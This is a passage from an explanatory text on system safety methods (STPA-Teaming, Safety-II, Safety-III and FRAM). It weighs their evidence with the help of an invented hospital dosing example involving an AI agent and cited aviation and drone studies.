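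Johnson tried the method on plans to bring uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations. He also applied a matching version of CAST to a 2003 friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot missile in the Iraq war. He compared his results with the official hazard analysis in the first case and the official investigation reports in the second. In both cases he found additional scenarios or influences and made additional recommendations. He calls the results promising, which seems suitably cautious because he designed the method himself and the official analysts had not been given the same task.

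The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment has since applied STPA-Coordination to people learning to operate a small drone swarm. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) studied a five-day certification course with a day and a half of classroom teaching, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Operators handled up to three drones and alternated between the roles of mission operator, who assigns tasks and watches what the drones find, and vehicle operator, who looks after launches, landings and batteries. The researchers collected voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and records of the debriefings.

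Their analysis draws on two sessions held on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one. The operators completed the other under low cloud and in poor visibility, and the researchers carried out a full STPA-Coordination analysis of that session.

Operators sometimes misjudged whether a colleague was giving an order or making a suggestion as an equal, particularly when switching roles, which delayed tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" were useful but sometimes came so often that operators missed things or responded late. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when the radio link failed or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensors the drones would prioritize and whether a drone would continue its task. Stensrud and colleagues recommend that the interface show each task's status and who has command authority, and that training include more changing scenarios.

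These problems are believable, and the remedies are fairly easy to apply. But the study is weak evidence for the method. The researchers don't report the number of operators and had no comparison group, so we can't tell how common the problems were or whether ordinary STPA, or an experienced instructor, would have found them. They did the analysis because observers had already noticed coordination problems on the course. Stensrud and colleagues write that the resulting constraints and training improved the operators' coordination, but they report no measurements from before and after. They are more careful about the simulator, noting that good coordination there may not carry over because it lacks the emotional stress, bad conditions and time pressure of real flying.

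### A vocabulary for teams

People in a good team divide up roles, hand tasks over and notice when a colleague needs help. Aerospace designers want machines to work with people, and with each other, in similar ways. In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), Kopeikin developed STPA-Teaming to find the hazards in such designs. The method is based on a framework from Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi's *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (2023), which uses seven structural dimensions to describe how a team is arranged.

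| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Types of controllers | People with people, people with machines, or machines with machines |
| Hierarchical structure | One supervises another, they are peers, or a mixture |
| Behavioural intent | Cooperative, adversarial, or with mixed motives |
| Connectivity | Global, local or disconnected |
| Information exchange | Active (messages), passive (observation), or none, so that each has to predict the others |
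| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, dynamic or ad hoc |
| Developmental origins | Designed together, or meeting for the first time in the field |

The arrangement influences how the controllers interact, and the framework divides these interactions into nine dynamics.

- Cognitive alignment: the controllers' process models agree, or fail to. A pharmacist and a nurse should have the same idea of why a dose is on hold.
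- Lateral coordination: controllers communicate without one commanding the other, as two nurses do when they divide up a ward.
- Mutually closing control loops: one controller supplies a part of the loop that another lacks. A nurse sees how a patient reacts and tells the pharmacist, who changes the dose.
- Shared authority: more than one controller can give the same command.
- Transfer of authority: one controller hands a task to another, for example at the end of a shift.
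- Dynamic authority: the commands open to a controller change. An agent might have permission to release routine doses by day but not at night.
- Dynamic hierarchy: the controllers' ranks change, as when a physician takes charge in an emergency.
- Dynamic membership: controllers join or leave, such as a second pharmacist who comes to help on a busy day.
- Dynamic connectivity: links between controllers appear or disappear, for example when the network goes down.

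Kopeikin and colleagues used this framework to classify 101 interactions from the aerospace literature. Each of the nine dynamics appeared in at least one design, and systems not yet in service tended to have more of them than systems already flying. But most of the examples came from a review of the literature on teaming, according to *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025). Researchers are more likely to discuss a planned system in that literature if it involves elaborate teamwork, which could explain at least part of the difference.

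### Unsafe combinations of commands

In ordinary STPA, an unsafe control action belongs to one controller, while in STPA-Teaming the analyst looks for unsafe combinations of control actions across the whole team. If two controllers can each give or not give two commands, there are four yes-or-no choices and 2⁴ = 16 combinations. With three controllers there are six choices and 2⁶ = 64 combinations. In general, n controllers with m commands each produce 2ⁿᵐ combinations.

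As with single commands, the analyst still has to find the context that makes a combination unsafe.

Timing adds more cases. For two controllers, Kopeikin and colleagues pair a command from one with a different command from the other, and consider whether the start or end of one command comes before the start or end of the other. There are two such pairs with four orderings each, for eight cases in total. In one case, controller 1 ends its command before controller 2 starts its own. If the process needs continuous control, it has none between the two commands.

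The search is meant to cover four kinds of problem with authority: gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches. In the hospital, a gap would occur if nobody made a necessary decision about a dose. Authority would overlap if the pharmacist could stop a dose that the nurse was releasing. A transfer could go wrong at lunchtime if one pharmacist left before the next understood which patients were waiting.

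Neogi and colleagues describe a mismatch between authority and responsibility, in which one controller is allowed to carry out an activity but another is responsible for the result. The hospital's agent, for example, chooses doses for which the pharmacist is responsible. The usual remedy is for the responsible controller to monitor the other, but monitoring takes time and information.

In a simulation by Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State, summarised by Neogi and colleagues, five electric delivery drones made 60 flights in a day. One had a deteriorating battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a flight. The researchers tried several forms of monitoring, and none detected the fault perfectly. Accuracy depended on who had which information and when they checked. Monitoring also added to everyone's workload, and when the workload was heavy, people or machines put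 off checks until it was too late. A missed check usually goes unnoticed when nothing is wrong.

### An authority gap in the hospital

An analyst can examine 64 combinations by hand, though it is tedious. A team of four controllers with three commands each would produce 4,096. Kopeikin therefore uses an algorithm that automates part of the work. It is based on abstraction, meaning the analyst leaves out details at first and restores them only where they matter.

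A simple version of the hospital example shows why this helps. Suppose managers let the agent, the pharmacist and the nurse each hold a dose or release it, and nobody may give a dose until someone has released it. Each of the three controllers can give or not give each of the two commands, which makes 64 combinations. The analyst can start by considering only whether anyone gives a command, ignoring who gives it.

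| What the team does | Combinations | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds or releases the dose | 1 | H-2, if the patient needs it |
| Someone holds it and nobody releases it | 7 | H-2, if the patient needs it |
| Someone releases it and nobody holds it | 7 | H-1, if the dose is too high |
| Someone holds it and someone releases it | 49 | H-1 or H-2, depending on which command prevails |

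There are seven ways for at least one of three controllers to give a command (2³ − 1), so there are 7 × 7 = 49 ways for both commands to occur. The analyst now has four cases to consider instead of 64, and adding another controller to the team would still leave four.

Analysts restore details where they affect the answer. If no controller can both hold and release the same dose, each of the three can hold, release or do nothing. That leaves 3³ = 27 combinations, 12 of which contain conflicting commands. Managers could resolve all 12 with a rule that a hold always prevails. The rule protects patients from an excessive dose, but makes it more important that someone removes a hold that is no longer needed.

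On a busy day, the agent follows R-1 and R-2 at noon, so it holds the doses and tells the pharmacist which patients are waiting. The late results show that one patient's kidneys are working normally, so the patient needs the usual dose. The agent's programmers assumed that a person would decide once the agent had told the pharmacist. The pharmacist assumes that the agent releases doses automatically once the results are in. The nurse sees the hold and assumes that the pharmacist has a reason for it. The agent, the pharmacist and the nurse could each release the dose, but none of them does, and the drug level in the patient's blood falls below the treatment range.

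An analyst using ordinary STPA could have written "the nurse does not release the dose when the patient needs it", and similar statements for the agent and the pharmacist. But each omission leads to the hazard only if the other two controllers also do nothing. Ordinary STPA does not prompt the analyst to look for why all three would do nothing at once.

STPA-Teaming has a separate stage for this. The analyst first considers causes inside each controller, then causes in the nine dynamics, and then the remaining ones, such as faulty feedback, much as in ordinary STPA. Here the controllers' process models disagree about who decides (cognitive alignment), the noon message looked like a handover to one party and not to the other (transfer of authority), and nobody told the nurse anything (lateral coordination). A further requirement follows:

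- R-3: Every held dose must have one named person who has to release or cancel it, and the agent must alert that person when the blood result arrives [H-2].

R-3 closes the gap, but with 100 patients it could send the pharmacist 100 alerts at 13:00. The Norwegian drone operators had trouble with far fewer machines, so the hospital would do better to send one list with the most urgent patients first.

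### The crewed and uncrewed aircraft

Kopeikin's main test case was a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. He found causal factors that a past hazard analysis of the same system had missed. These factors came from unsafe combinations of commands, which he traced to the team's collaborative dynamics. Neogi and colleagues report that such applications focused on the pilot and the uncrewed aircraft as they carried out shared tasks, and that refining the combinations revealed some that a more abstract analysis would have hidden. An analyst who stops refining too early may therefore miss an important combination.

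The result supports the extension only moderately, because a later analyst can build on earlier work and usually finds something new, whatever the method. A longer list of causes also doesn't prove that the additions are important.

Ordinary STPA can also find problems that arise from interactions. In an example that Kopeikin and colleagues take from an earlier study, an operator supervises a fleet of uncrewed aircraft through planning software. The operator approves a plan too late, when it no longer fits the mission, because the software revises its plans so often that the operator is always reviewing the next one. The analysts found this without looking for combinations. STPA-Teaming adds a systematic way to look for them, which matters more as teams become larger and their roles less fixed.

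A second application suggests that the method can be useful before there is a detailed design. Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024) applies it to an early concept for aircraft that communicate by laser. The beams need a clear line of sight and very precise pointing, so the aircraft have to coordinate closely to keep a link. Bishop identified coordination flaws and component failures that could break the link, and used them to develop recommendations for the designers. She too was a student of Leveson's, and Neogi is a co-author of the original framework, so most of the evidence for STPA-Teaming comes from people close to its development.

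Analysts still use rules of thumb to trace an unsafe combination to its causes, and the researchers would like a standard template that shows these relationships in the control structure. Neogi and colleagues expect some hazards to escape any design process. So far, mostly pilots have dealt with these hazards, and there is little data on how they do it.

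## What does Safety-II add, and what do its critics say?

Safety-II is an attempt to learn how people deal with hazards that designers did not foresee. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist, argues that people in hospitals, control rooms and cockpits prevent accidents every day by adjusting how they work. He thinks safety managers rarely notice this because they mostly study days when something went wrong.

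Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, set out the argument for Safety-II in health care. They took their inspiration from a 2013 aviation white paper with the same title by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, which explains why an industry with a good safety record might want a new approach. IATA, the airlines' association, had counted 2012 as the safest year yet. But EUROCONTROL expected traffic to keep growing, so the accident rate would have to keep falling just to stop the number of accidents from rising.

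### One source for success and failure

Safety-I is Hollnagel's name for the view that safety means having as few things as possible go wrong. Managers who hold this view respond to an accident or an identified risk by looking for the cause, then removing it or adding a barrier. They assume that each part of the system, including each person, either works or fails. In Safety-II, safety is the system's ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right.

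If an activity fails once in 10,000 attempts, it succeeds 9,999 times, and an organisation that investigates only the failures ignores nearly everything that happens. Hospital care fails much more often. Hollnagel and colleagues put the rate at a few per cent of inpatients, or up to 10 per cent depending on how one counts, but most care still goes well.

They do not think that procedures can explain this, because nobody could follow every procedure. An emergency physician who read fifty pages of guidance for every patient with a headache would have almost no time left to treat anyone, and some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies formally in force. Staff adjust their work to the time, information and equipment they have, which are nearly always short, so the adjustments are approximate. They are usually good enough, but sometimes several combine to produce a bad outcome.

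An accident of this kind may involve no broken part. The conditions behind it, such as a nurse's headache or a quarrel between two departments over resources, may be gone by the time an investigator arrives. Hollnagel and colleagues call such an outcome emergent, meaning that nobody can explain it by taking the system apart and tracing a failure to its origin. But they write that most adverse events in health care are simple enough for the familiar methods, or can be treated as if they were.

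### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Safety-II distinguishes work-as-imagined, which is what managers, designers and regulators believe happens or should happen, from work-as-done, which is what actually happens. Hollnagel and colleagues trace confidence in work-as-imagined to Frederick Taylor's Scientific Management of the early twentieth century, whose practitioners timed workers' movements to find the best way of doing each job. Many safety programmes similarly try to make staff follow procedures exactly. But the people who write procedures hear about the work late, and at second or third hand.

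Much of the difference between the two comes from what Hollnagel calls the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People have to divide limited time and effort between preparing a task and carrying it out. Most workplaces reward efficiency, so people prepare less, even though earlier preparation is often why people can work quickly.

In the invented hospital, managers imagine that the pharmacist gives every proposal the same attention, which would be 72 seconds on a busy day. The pharmacist might instead approve the 80 proposals for a usual dose in 30 seconds each. This would take 40 minutes and leave 80 minutes for the 20 patients whose dose the agent proposes changing, or four minutes each. The adjustment is sensible and works on nearly all busy days. It fails when a blood result showing that a patient's kidneys are slowing arrives late, because the agent then proposes the usual dose and the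 pharmacist approves it in 30 seconds.

The pharmacist approves 80 doses this quickly on every busy day, almost always without harm, so haste alone explains little. An investigator who read only the injured patient's record would miss this and might conclude that the pharmacist had rushed. The investigator also needs the uneventful cases for comparison, as a medical researcher needs a control group. A rule requiring equal time for every proposal would also take almost three minutes from each of the 20 patients who now get a careful check.

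This is the best argument for Safety-II. Hollnagel's broader claim that "things basically happen in the same way" whatever the outcome goes too far if taken literally. The patient's kidneys were different on the day of the injury, and the investigator still has to find that difference.

### Putting the idea to use

The white paper advises safety staff to leave the office and watch what people do when nothing unusual happens, including which shortages they make up for and which situations they avoid. Safety staff should choose what to study by how often it happens rather than by how much harm it did, because frequent events are easier to understand and change. The paper also advises managers to give staff time to talk about their work, and to count that time as an investment in productivity as well as safety.

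An observer in the hospital would soon learn how the pharmacist sorts proposals, but would take longer to learn that the sorting fails when results are late. If one day in 20 were busy, an observer who spent ten days in the pharmacy would have only about a 40% chance of seeing a busy day (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and there might be no patient whose kidneys had slowed that day. Asking the pharmacist what makes a day difficult would help, because people remember far more days than an observer can attend.

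Hollnagel developed the practical side further in his book *Safety-II in Practice*. An organisation performs resiliently, in his account, if it has four potentials:

- The potential to respond, which means knowing what to do when conditions change. Who helps the pharmacist when 100 proposals arrive?
- The potential to monitor, which means watching for anything that could soon affect the work. Does anyone keep track of when laboratory results come in?
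- The potential to learn from experience, including successes. Do staff ever discuss a busy day on which no patient came to harm?
- The potential to anticipate developments further ahead. What would happen if the hospital opened another ward and the agent made 150 proposals a day?

They depend on one another. For example, if nobody watches the laboratory's delays, the pharmacist will not know to call for help until the proposals are already waiting.

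Hollnagel's Resilience Assessment Grid is a questionnaire for assessing the potentials. It has a set of questions for each potential, which the assessor adapts to the workplace. Staff rate their organisation on each question, and the assessor plots the ratings on a radar chart. Repeating the exercise later shows how the ratings have changed. Because the questions differ between workplaces, the results are better for comparing an organisation with its own past than with other organisations.

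The ratings are opinions, though, and a confident department may rate itself highly. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, describes an older attempt to measure safety by what organisations do well. Construction firms in Australia have used "positive performance indicators" since 1994. These mostly measured whether the firms had carried out their safety processes, and researchers have rarely found a reliable link between the indicators and outcomes. Hollnagel's questions are about different things, but the grid's ratings also need to be checked against outcomes.

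### Running out of room to adapt

David Woods studies what happens when people's adjustments are no longer enough. According to Cooper, Woods observed in 2015 that researchers were using "resilience" for four different ideas: recovery after a shock, robustness, the opposite of brittleness, and the design of networks that can keep adapting as conditions change. His theory of graceful extensibility, published in 2018, develops the third idea.

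In this theory, every unit, whether a person, team or organisation, can handle only a limited range of situations, and surprises will eventually fall outside it. Woods calls a unit's remaining ability to respond its capacity for manoeuvre. As demands use this up, the unit approaches saturation, where it can no longer respond to new demands. A brittle system performs well until it reaches saturation and then fails suddenly, while a system with graceful extensibility brings in extra capacity beforehand. Because its own capacity is limited, each unit depends on neighbours who are willing to help even though their own work may suffer.

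Suppose the pharmacist needs at least one minute on average to check a proposal properly. On a normal day, 60 proposals take 60 of the 120 minutes available, which leaves an hour for surprises. On a busy day, 100 proposals leave only 20 minutes. The pharmacist finishes on time on both days, so a manager who looks only at completed work sees no difference. But if the agent waits for the late results on a busy day, as R-1 requires, the pharmacist has 60 minutes for 100 minutes of work and is well past saturation.

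Woods and his colleagues describe three patterns in which adaptive systems break down. The first is exhaustion, in which people compensate for a growing problem until they suddenly can't. In the second, groups work at cross-purposes, as when each ward marks every laboratory request as urgent to protect its own patients. In the third, people continue with a routine that used to work after conditions have changed. The hospital that Cook and Rasmussen described had exhausted its spare beds, so no ward could lend any to another, and a patient waiting for a ride home could hold up an operating room.

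Under the theory, managers should look at how much spare capacity is left and who could lend more, which average performance figures don't show. This capacity is harder to measure in a real case than in an invented one. Nobody in a real pharmacy knows how short a check can be before it stops working, and Rasmussen had the same difficulty with his boundary.

### Leveson's Safety-III

In 2006 Leveson edited one of the first books on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods. But the 2015 white paper groups her model, STAMP, with Reason's Swiss cheese model, because it says that investigators using either one reason backwards from an accident to its causes. Leveson responded in *Safety III* (2020), which is more than a hundred pages long and calls Safety-II "a giant step backward". *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) is shorter and applies the argument to health care. It goes through Hollnagel's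 table comparing Safety-I with Safety-II and adds two columns, one for standard safety engineering and one for the systems approach on which STAMP is based. She calls this approach Safety-III for convenience. The table below condenses the first three columns.

| | Safety-I, as Hollnagel describes it | Safety-II | Standard safety engineering, as Leveson describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | As few things as possible go wrong | As many things as possible go right | Freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable |
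| When managers act | After an event, or once they judge a risk unacceptable | All the time, by trying to anticipate events | Mostly beforehand, by controlling hazards |
| Explanation of accidents | Failures and malfunctions | Everyday adjustments, which usually succeed | Chains of failure events |
| People | Mainly a liability | A resource for flexibility | Expected to be flexible when hazards occur |
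| Variability | Harmful | Inevitable and useful | A concern only outside safe boundaries |

Leveson first argues that Safety-I is a straw man. She writes that a purely reactive safety effort has never been the normal practice in any industry. Hospitals sterilise instruments before anyone catches an infection, and aircraft designers use connectors that fit only one way so that nobody can join the wrong wires. She says that in 40 years she never met an engineer who believed that designers could foresee everything, and that engineers generally don't want to get rid of people. According to her, the US aviation regulator has safety reasons for resisting airlines' wish for single-pilot cockpits.

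Leveson is right about prevention, since analysts use fault trees and FMEA before an accident happens. But her reading of Hollnagel is not entirely fair. The white paper's definition of Safety-I includes acting on a risk identified in advance, so it does not describe people who only wait for accidents. And the table largely confirms what Hollnagel says about how accidents are explained. Leveson writes that standard engineering attributes accidents to linear chains of failure events and looks for a root cause at the start of the chain. Hollnagel and colleagues were also writing about hospitals, which had borrowed the simpler industrial models, and Leveson agrees that hospitals are less systematic about prevention than most industries.

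Her second criticism is that things can "go right" without making anyone safer. Patients may enjoy their meals, or a hospital may raise its profits by cutting staff. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while releasing more pollution. More successes therefore don't have to mean fewer accidents. This is a fair criticism of the slogan. A hospital that wants to use Safety-II has to state which outcomes matter for safety, and will end up with something close to STPA's list of losses.

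Leveson also doubts that anyone can learn much from success. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose. If staff skip a step and nothing happens, they conclude that skipping it is safe. She sees no reason for an investigator to study how things usually go right, since engineers already know why brakes normally stop a car.

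That is true of brakes, which engineers designed, but less true of pharmacists. In one of Leveson's own cases, for example, a patient did not receive a necessary drug before surgery. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and leaving it out had done no harm. But this type of operation was new to the hospital, and nobody had told her that it required the drug. Doctors and nurses did not usually discuss the drug because they had never needed to, and everyone thought someone else was giving it. The hospital found these causes only after the third such event, when investigators used Leveson's methods. To explain the omission, they had to establish how the handover normally went, which is what Hollnagel recommends.

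### Designing for variability

Hollnagel and colleagues write that nobody can manage safety "by imposing constraints on normal work", because the variability that leads to bad outcomes also produces good ones. Leveson, whose method consists of finding and enforcing constraints, considers this plainly wrong. Airlines require pilots to lock the cockpit door. The copilot of the Germanwings flight used the lock to shut the captain out and flew into a mountain, but the lock also keeps out attackers, who are the more likely danger. Drivers who need to stop suddenly should brake as they have learned to, not improvise.

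Leveson agrees that people usually have good reasons for varying what they do, and wants designers to make that variation safe. Drawing on Rasmussen, she argues that people can rescue a system only if they can tell that something is going wrong, get accurate information about its current state in time to use it, and have some means of intervening. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, well-trained operators tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded electrical equipment in the basement, which cut off their information and their means of control.

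These conditions give a designer a list to check one by one, which Safety-II lacks. The hospital pharmacist's screen doesn't show the date of the blood sample, so the first two conditions fail, however skilled the pharmacist is. The third holds, since the pharmacist can reject a dose. But somebody has to watch the work to learn that the pharmacist checks usual doses in 30 seconds, and that a date in small print would go unread at that speed. The designer could not have learned this from the conditions.

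### The dispute over resonance

Hollnagel explains how adjustments combine through functional resonance, an analogy with physics, where small vibrations can reinforce one another. He built the FRAM method on this idea. Leveson disputes his claim that FRAM is a method without a model, because it rests on four stated principles about how things happen, and in engineering such a set of assumptions is a model. She considers a FRAM diagram a specification, a description of how functions connect, and knows of no technique for analysing one. The diagram also looks to her almost identical to a 1960s notation that engineers have found practical only for fairly simple processes. She also argues that resonance can't be a general theory of accidents, because corrosion in a tank or a leak of brake fluid doesn't involve anyone's approximate adjustments. She adds that neither of Hollnagel's two books on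 Safety-II explains a real accident by resonance.

The objection about scope is convincing but limited. A theory of how people's adjustments combine does not explain corroded metal, so a plant with old tanks needs other methods as well. The missing examples are a weakness of the books. Her verdict on FRAM deserves less weight, because she states that she has no experience with the method and cannot evaluate it. Published applications are better evidence than the two books about whether analysts can learn anything from the diagrams.

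### Cooper and Aven

In an article published online in 2020 and in a journal issue in August 2022, Cooper groups Safety-II with two related movements, Safety Differently and Human and Organizational Performance, under the label "New View". He objects that they offer untested propositions, have no methods of their own for improving safety apart from FRAM as an analytical tool, and lack peer-reviewed evidence that they reduce injuries.

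Much of what the New View does offer seems old to Cooper. Specialists in task analysis have compared planned with actual work since the 1960s, and safety law in many countries already requires employers to involve workers. He is right about the history, but the idea's age doesn't make it less useful to a hospital that has never made the comparison. Two of his criticisms are also hard to reconcile. In the article's published highlights, he writes that all New View practices are really Safety-I, but also that New View philosophies are diametrically opposed to Safety-I.

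Because critics group the three movements together, some of their criticism doesn't apply to all three. Sidney Dekker, who coined the name Safety Differently, has called for "safety anarchists" who trust people more than process. Hollnagel and colleagues ask managers to support everyday adjustments and to watch how they combine, which isn't anarchy. Cooper himself notes that Hollnagel does not count Safety-II as New View. *The ‘new view’ of human error. Origins, ambiguities, successes and critiques* discusses ambiguities in the New View label.

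Cooper also warns against being satisfied with a high success rate. In 2019, 5,333 of roughly 125 million American workers died from injuries at work. A survival rate of 99.9% would have meant about 125,000 deaths. A tiny share of failures can therefore mean many deaths, but this is not an argument against studying successful work, because nobody proposes to stop at 99.9%.

Cooper's most direct comparison comes from deep-sea fishing, where captains decide alone whether to keep fishing in dangerous conditions. When people make such decisions without constraints, the risk of a fatal event approaches one in 100 per exposure, according to research he cites, and formal safety structures have halved the industry's rate of fatal incidents. He presents this as a comparison of the two philosophies in practice. But the captains were not applying Safety-II, and no organisation around them studied their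 adjustments, so the figures are evidence of the value of formal safety structures but are little evidence about Safety-II.

*A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* (Aven, 2022) is more conciliatory. It argues that combining safety science with risk science, the study of how to assess and handle risk, would give a fuller understanding of all three approaches. This would be useful because Hollnagel and Leveson, who agree on little else, both distrust numerical estimates of risk. In the hospital, managers would have to ask how often a late result coincides with failing kidneys, and how sure they can be of the answer.

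### Which disagreements matter

Hollnagel and colleagues had already answered some of these objections in the white paper. They call Safety-I and Safety-II complementary and want to keep many existing methods. They also warn managers to stay alert to possible failure and not to look only for evidence that all is well. Leveson is frustrated that Hollnagel spends 200 pages criticizing current practice and then recommends continuing it. Hollnagel has since moved further from treating safety as a separate subject. Cooper reports that in 2020 Hollnagel announced a next step called "Synesis", which merges safety, quality and production in one management system. This would remove the oddity of counting good meals as safety, but a manager would still have to decide what to do when production and safety conflict.

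Much of the dispute is about definitions. Hollnagel uses "emergent" to mean unexplainable by decomposition, while Leveson uses it for any property that arises from interactions, including those engineers predict and design for, such as the flow of traffic through an airspace. "Linear" means proportional in one argument and sequential in another. Whether Safety-I describes anybody accurately is mostly a historical question, and an analyst can leave it open. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) looks beyond the usual comparisons of rival theories and draws on sociological studies of how science works.

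Other disagreements would change what an analyst does in practice. Hollnagel and colleagues would choose what to study by how often it happens, whereas an analyst using STPA starts from the worst outcomes. In the hospital, an analyst using Safety-II would look first at the pharmacist's daily sorting, and one using STPA would look first at the one patient with failing kidneys. Both approaches lead to the late blood result, but an analyst with limited time has to choose where to start. Where a single event can kill, the worst case is the better starting point, because a rare combination of conditions may never occur while anyone is watching.

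The two schools also differ on what to do about a risky adjustment. Leveson would look for a constraint, such as R-1. An adherent of Safety-II would first ask how the constraint affects the rest of the work, and would notice that R-1 takes an hour of the pharmacist's time. An STPA analyst can discover this too by repeating the analysis for the pharmacist, but needs to know how the pharmacist really spends the two hours, which the control structure does not show. The methods therefore complement each other here more than their creators' polemics suggest.

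### Do Safety-II programmes make anyone safer?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has reason to ask what Safety-II would add, because its existing methods have worked well. The FAA says a joint programme with industry cut the fatality risk in commercial aviation by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and it has since met a further goal of halving fatalities per 100 million people on board. In *Safety II White Paper*, Coville, Guruswamy and colleagues (2024) looked for what could come next. They work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that advises the FAA. A MITRE literature review found many theoretical views on Safety-II but few operational applications that had immediately benefited government or industry.

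Coville and colleagues therefore proposed three methods and tried them on runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. In the first, analysts list the barriers against an accident and record which of them worked in a given event. In the second, they examine an event by asking 18 standard questions about resilience, from the point of view of each person involved and of the system as a whole. In the third, they compare work-as-imagined with work-as-done, using a large language model that draws on the FAA's guidance documents and on safety reports that aviation staff submit voluntarily.

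The team applied the first method to four recent incursions and the second to a near-collision at Austin airport in Texas on 4 February 2023, where the arriving crew's quick action helped avert a disaster. They applied the third to 1,700 reports from October 2018 to February 2024. Variability in how people acted often contributed to incursions, but it was also a main reason incursions so rarely ended in a fatal accident. This finding supports Hollnagel's central claim in a setting with good records.

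The study doesn't show better outcomes, because nobody changed anything and then measured the result. The reports also concern incursions, which are failures that ended well rather than ordinary work. A list of barriers that held or failed also resembles what the Swiss cheese model would produce. MITRE recommends that the FAA adopt all three methods, which seems reasonable for studying near misses, but there is not yet proof that they prevent accidents.

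Safety-II has attracted much interest in health care, and *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, De Vos and Sujan, 2022) discusses the difficulty of putting it into practice there. Leveson wrote in 2026 that it was still not widely practised in any field. She calls her own alternative, Safety-III, "promising and proven", but its record in practice also has gaps. Aviation's falling accident rates came largely from what she classes as standard safety engineering, and the health care applications she lists are largely student theses and workshop presentations.

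Harm is hard to use as a measure when it is rare. Suppose one dose in 10,000 injures a patient and a Safety-II programme halves the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital would need to see about 47 injuries before the change and then observe an equal number of doses afterwards. At 100 doses a day, the period before the change alone would take almost 13 years. Airlines are in much the same position, which is one reason to look for other measures. But if 5% of inpatients suffer harm, which is within the range that Hollnagel and colleagues give, 47 cases occur among only 940 patients. A real trial would need more patients, because those on one ward share staff and routines and so are not independent. A group of hospitals could still run one within a year or two, so rarity is a much weaker excuse for not measuring harm in health care than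 it is in aviation.

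## How does FRAM trace harm to ordinary variation in work?

A hospital can use FRAM to study its ordinary work without waiting for such a trial. In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, a short guide for practitioners, Hollnagel (2018) asks the analyst to model how people usually carry out an activity, describe how each part of it varies, and look for ways those variations could combine. After an accident, investigators likewise model how the activity happens when it goes well before they ask what was different this time.

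### Four principles and a borrowed word

FRAM rests on four principles. The first two, shared with Safety-II, are that success and failure have the same source and that people's adjustments are only approximate. The third is emergence. Variation in one activity is rarely large enough to cause an accident, or even to count as a failure, but variations in several activities can combine into an outcome out of proportion to any of them. The fourth is functional resonance, which is how these variations combine. Variation in one activity can amplify or damp variation in another.

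Functional resonance is the noticeable variability that emerges when the everyday variability of several activities interacts in a way nobody intended. The word "resonance" comes from mechanics. Even small pushes can add up to a large movement of a child's swing if they come at the right frequency. Hollnagel borrows the idea that small influences, each harmless alone, can have a large effect together.

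The rest of the physics of resonance has no counterpart in FRAM. An engineer can calculate the resonant frequency of a weight on a spring from the mass and the stiffness, and design a machine to avoid it, but a hospital has no such frequency. Variations in its work also need to coincide only once to cause harm, whereas a swing needs many pushes to go high. Hollnagel calls the resonance functional rather than stochastic because the variations are not purely random. People behave and respond to one another with some regularity, so an analyst can hope to foresee some of the combinations.

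According to *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, a summary on the method's website, a simple combination of causal links cannot explain resonance. This claim seems too strong. In the hospital case below, each step follows from earlier ones in an ordinary way, and the outcome is hard to foresee because every step looks normal.

### Functions and their aspects

The analyst first names the functions. A function is an activity that produces a result, whether a person, an organisation or a machine carries it out. Its name is a verb phrase such as "sample blood". The analyst describes each function by up to six aspects, shown in the diagram as the corners of a hexagon. For the pharmacist's review of the agent's proposals, the aspects might be as follows.

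| Aspect | Meaning | In the pharmacist's review |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it turns into the output | The agent's proposals |
| Output | The result | Approved and rejected doses |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function can begin | A pharmacist is on duty |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up while it runs | The patients' records |
| Control | What guides or supervises the function | The hospital's dosing guideline |
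| Time | When the function must happen, or how long it may take | Two hours |

Unlike a precondition, an input signals a function to begin. Every function under study needs at least an input and an output, but describing only these produces an ordinary flow chart.

Two functions are coupled if the output of one is also an aspect of the other. A free program called the FRAM Model Visualiser automatically draws the lines between coupled functions and puts a red ring around any aspect that lacks a source or a destination. In Hollnagel's teaching example, making a cup of instant noodles, the cook has to wait two to three minutes. The waiting time needs a source in the model, so the analyst adds a function that nobody had thought to mention, "read the instructions".

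Each new function has aspects of its own, so a model could grow forever. Hollnagel's stopping rule is to treat some functions as background, assuming that they stay constant during the activity. The analyst records only what a background function supplies. That output can still be wrong, as when an instruction contains the same error every day.

The hospital model needs five foreground functions. "Sample blood" produces the samples that start "report result". A noon signal starts "propose dose", and the kidney result is a resource for this function, which the agent uses in whatever state it finds. The proposals start "review", and the approved doses start "give drug". A background function, in which managers set the timetable, supplies the 08:00 round, the noon signal and the pharmacist's two hours. Requirement R-1 from the STPA, that the agent wait for that day's result, would turn the result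 from a resource into a precondition.

### How the busy day combines two variations

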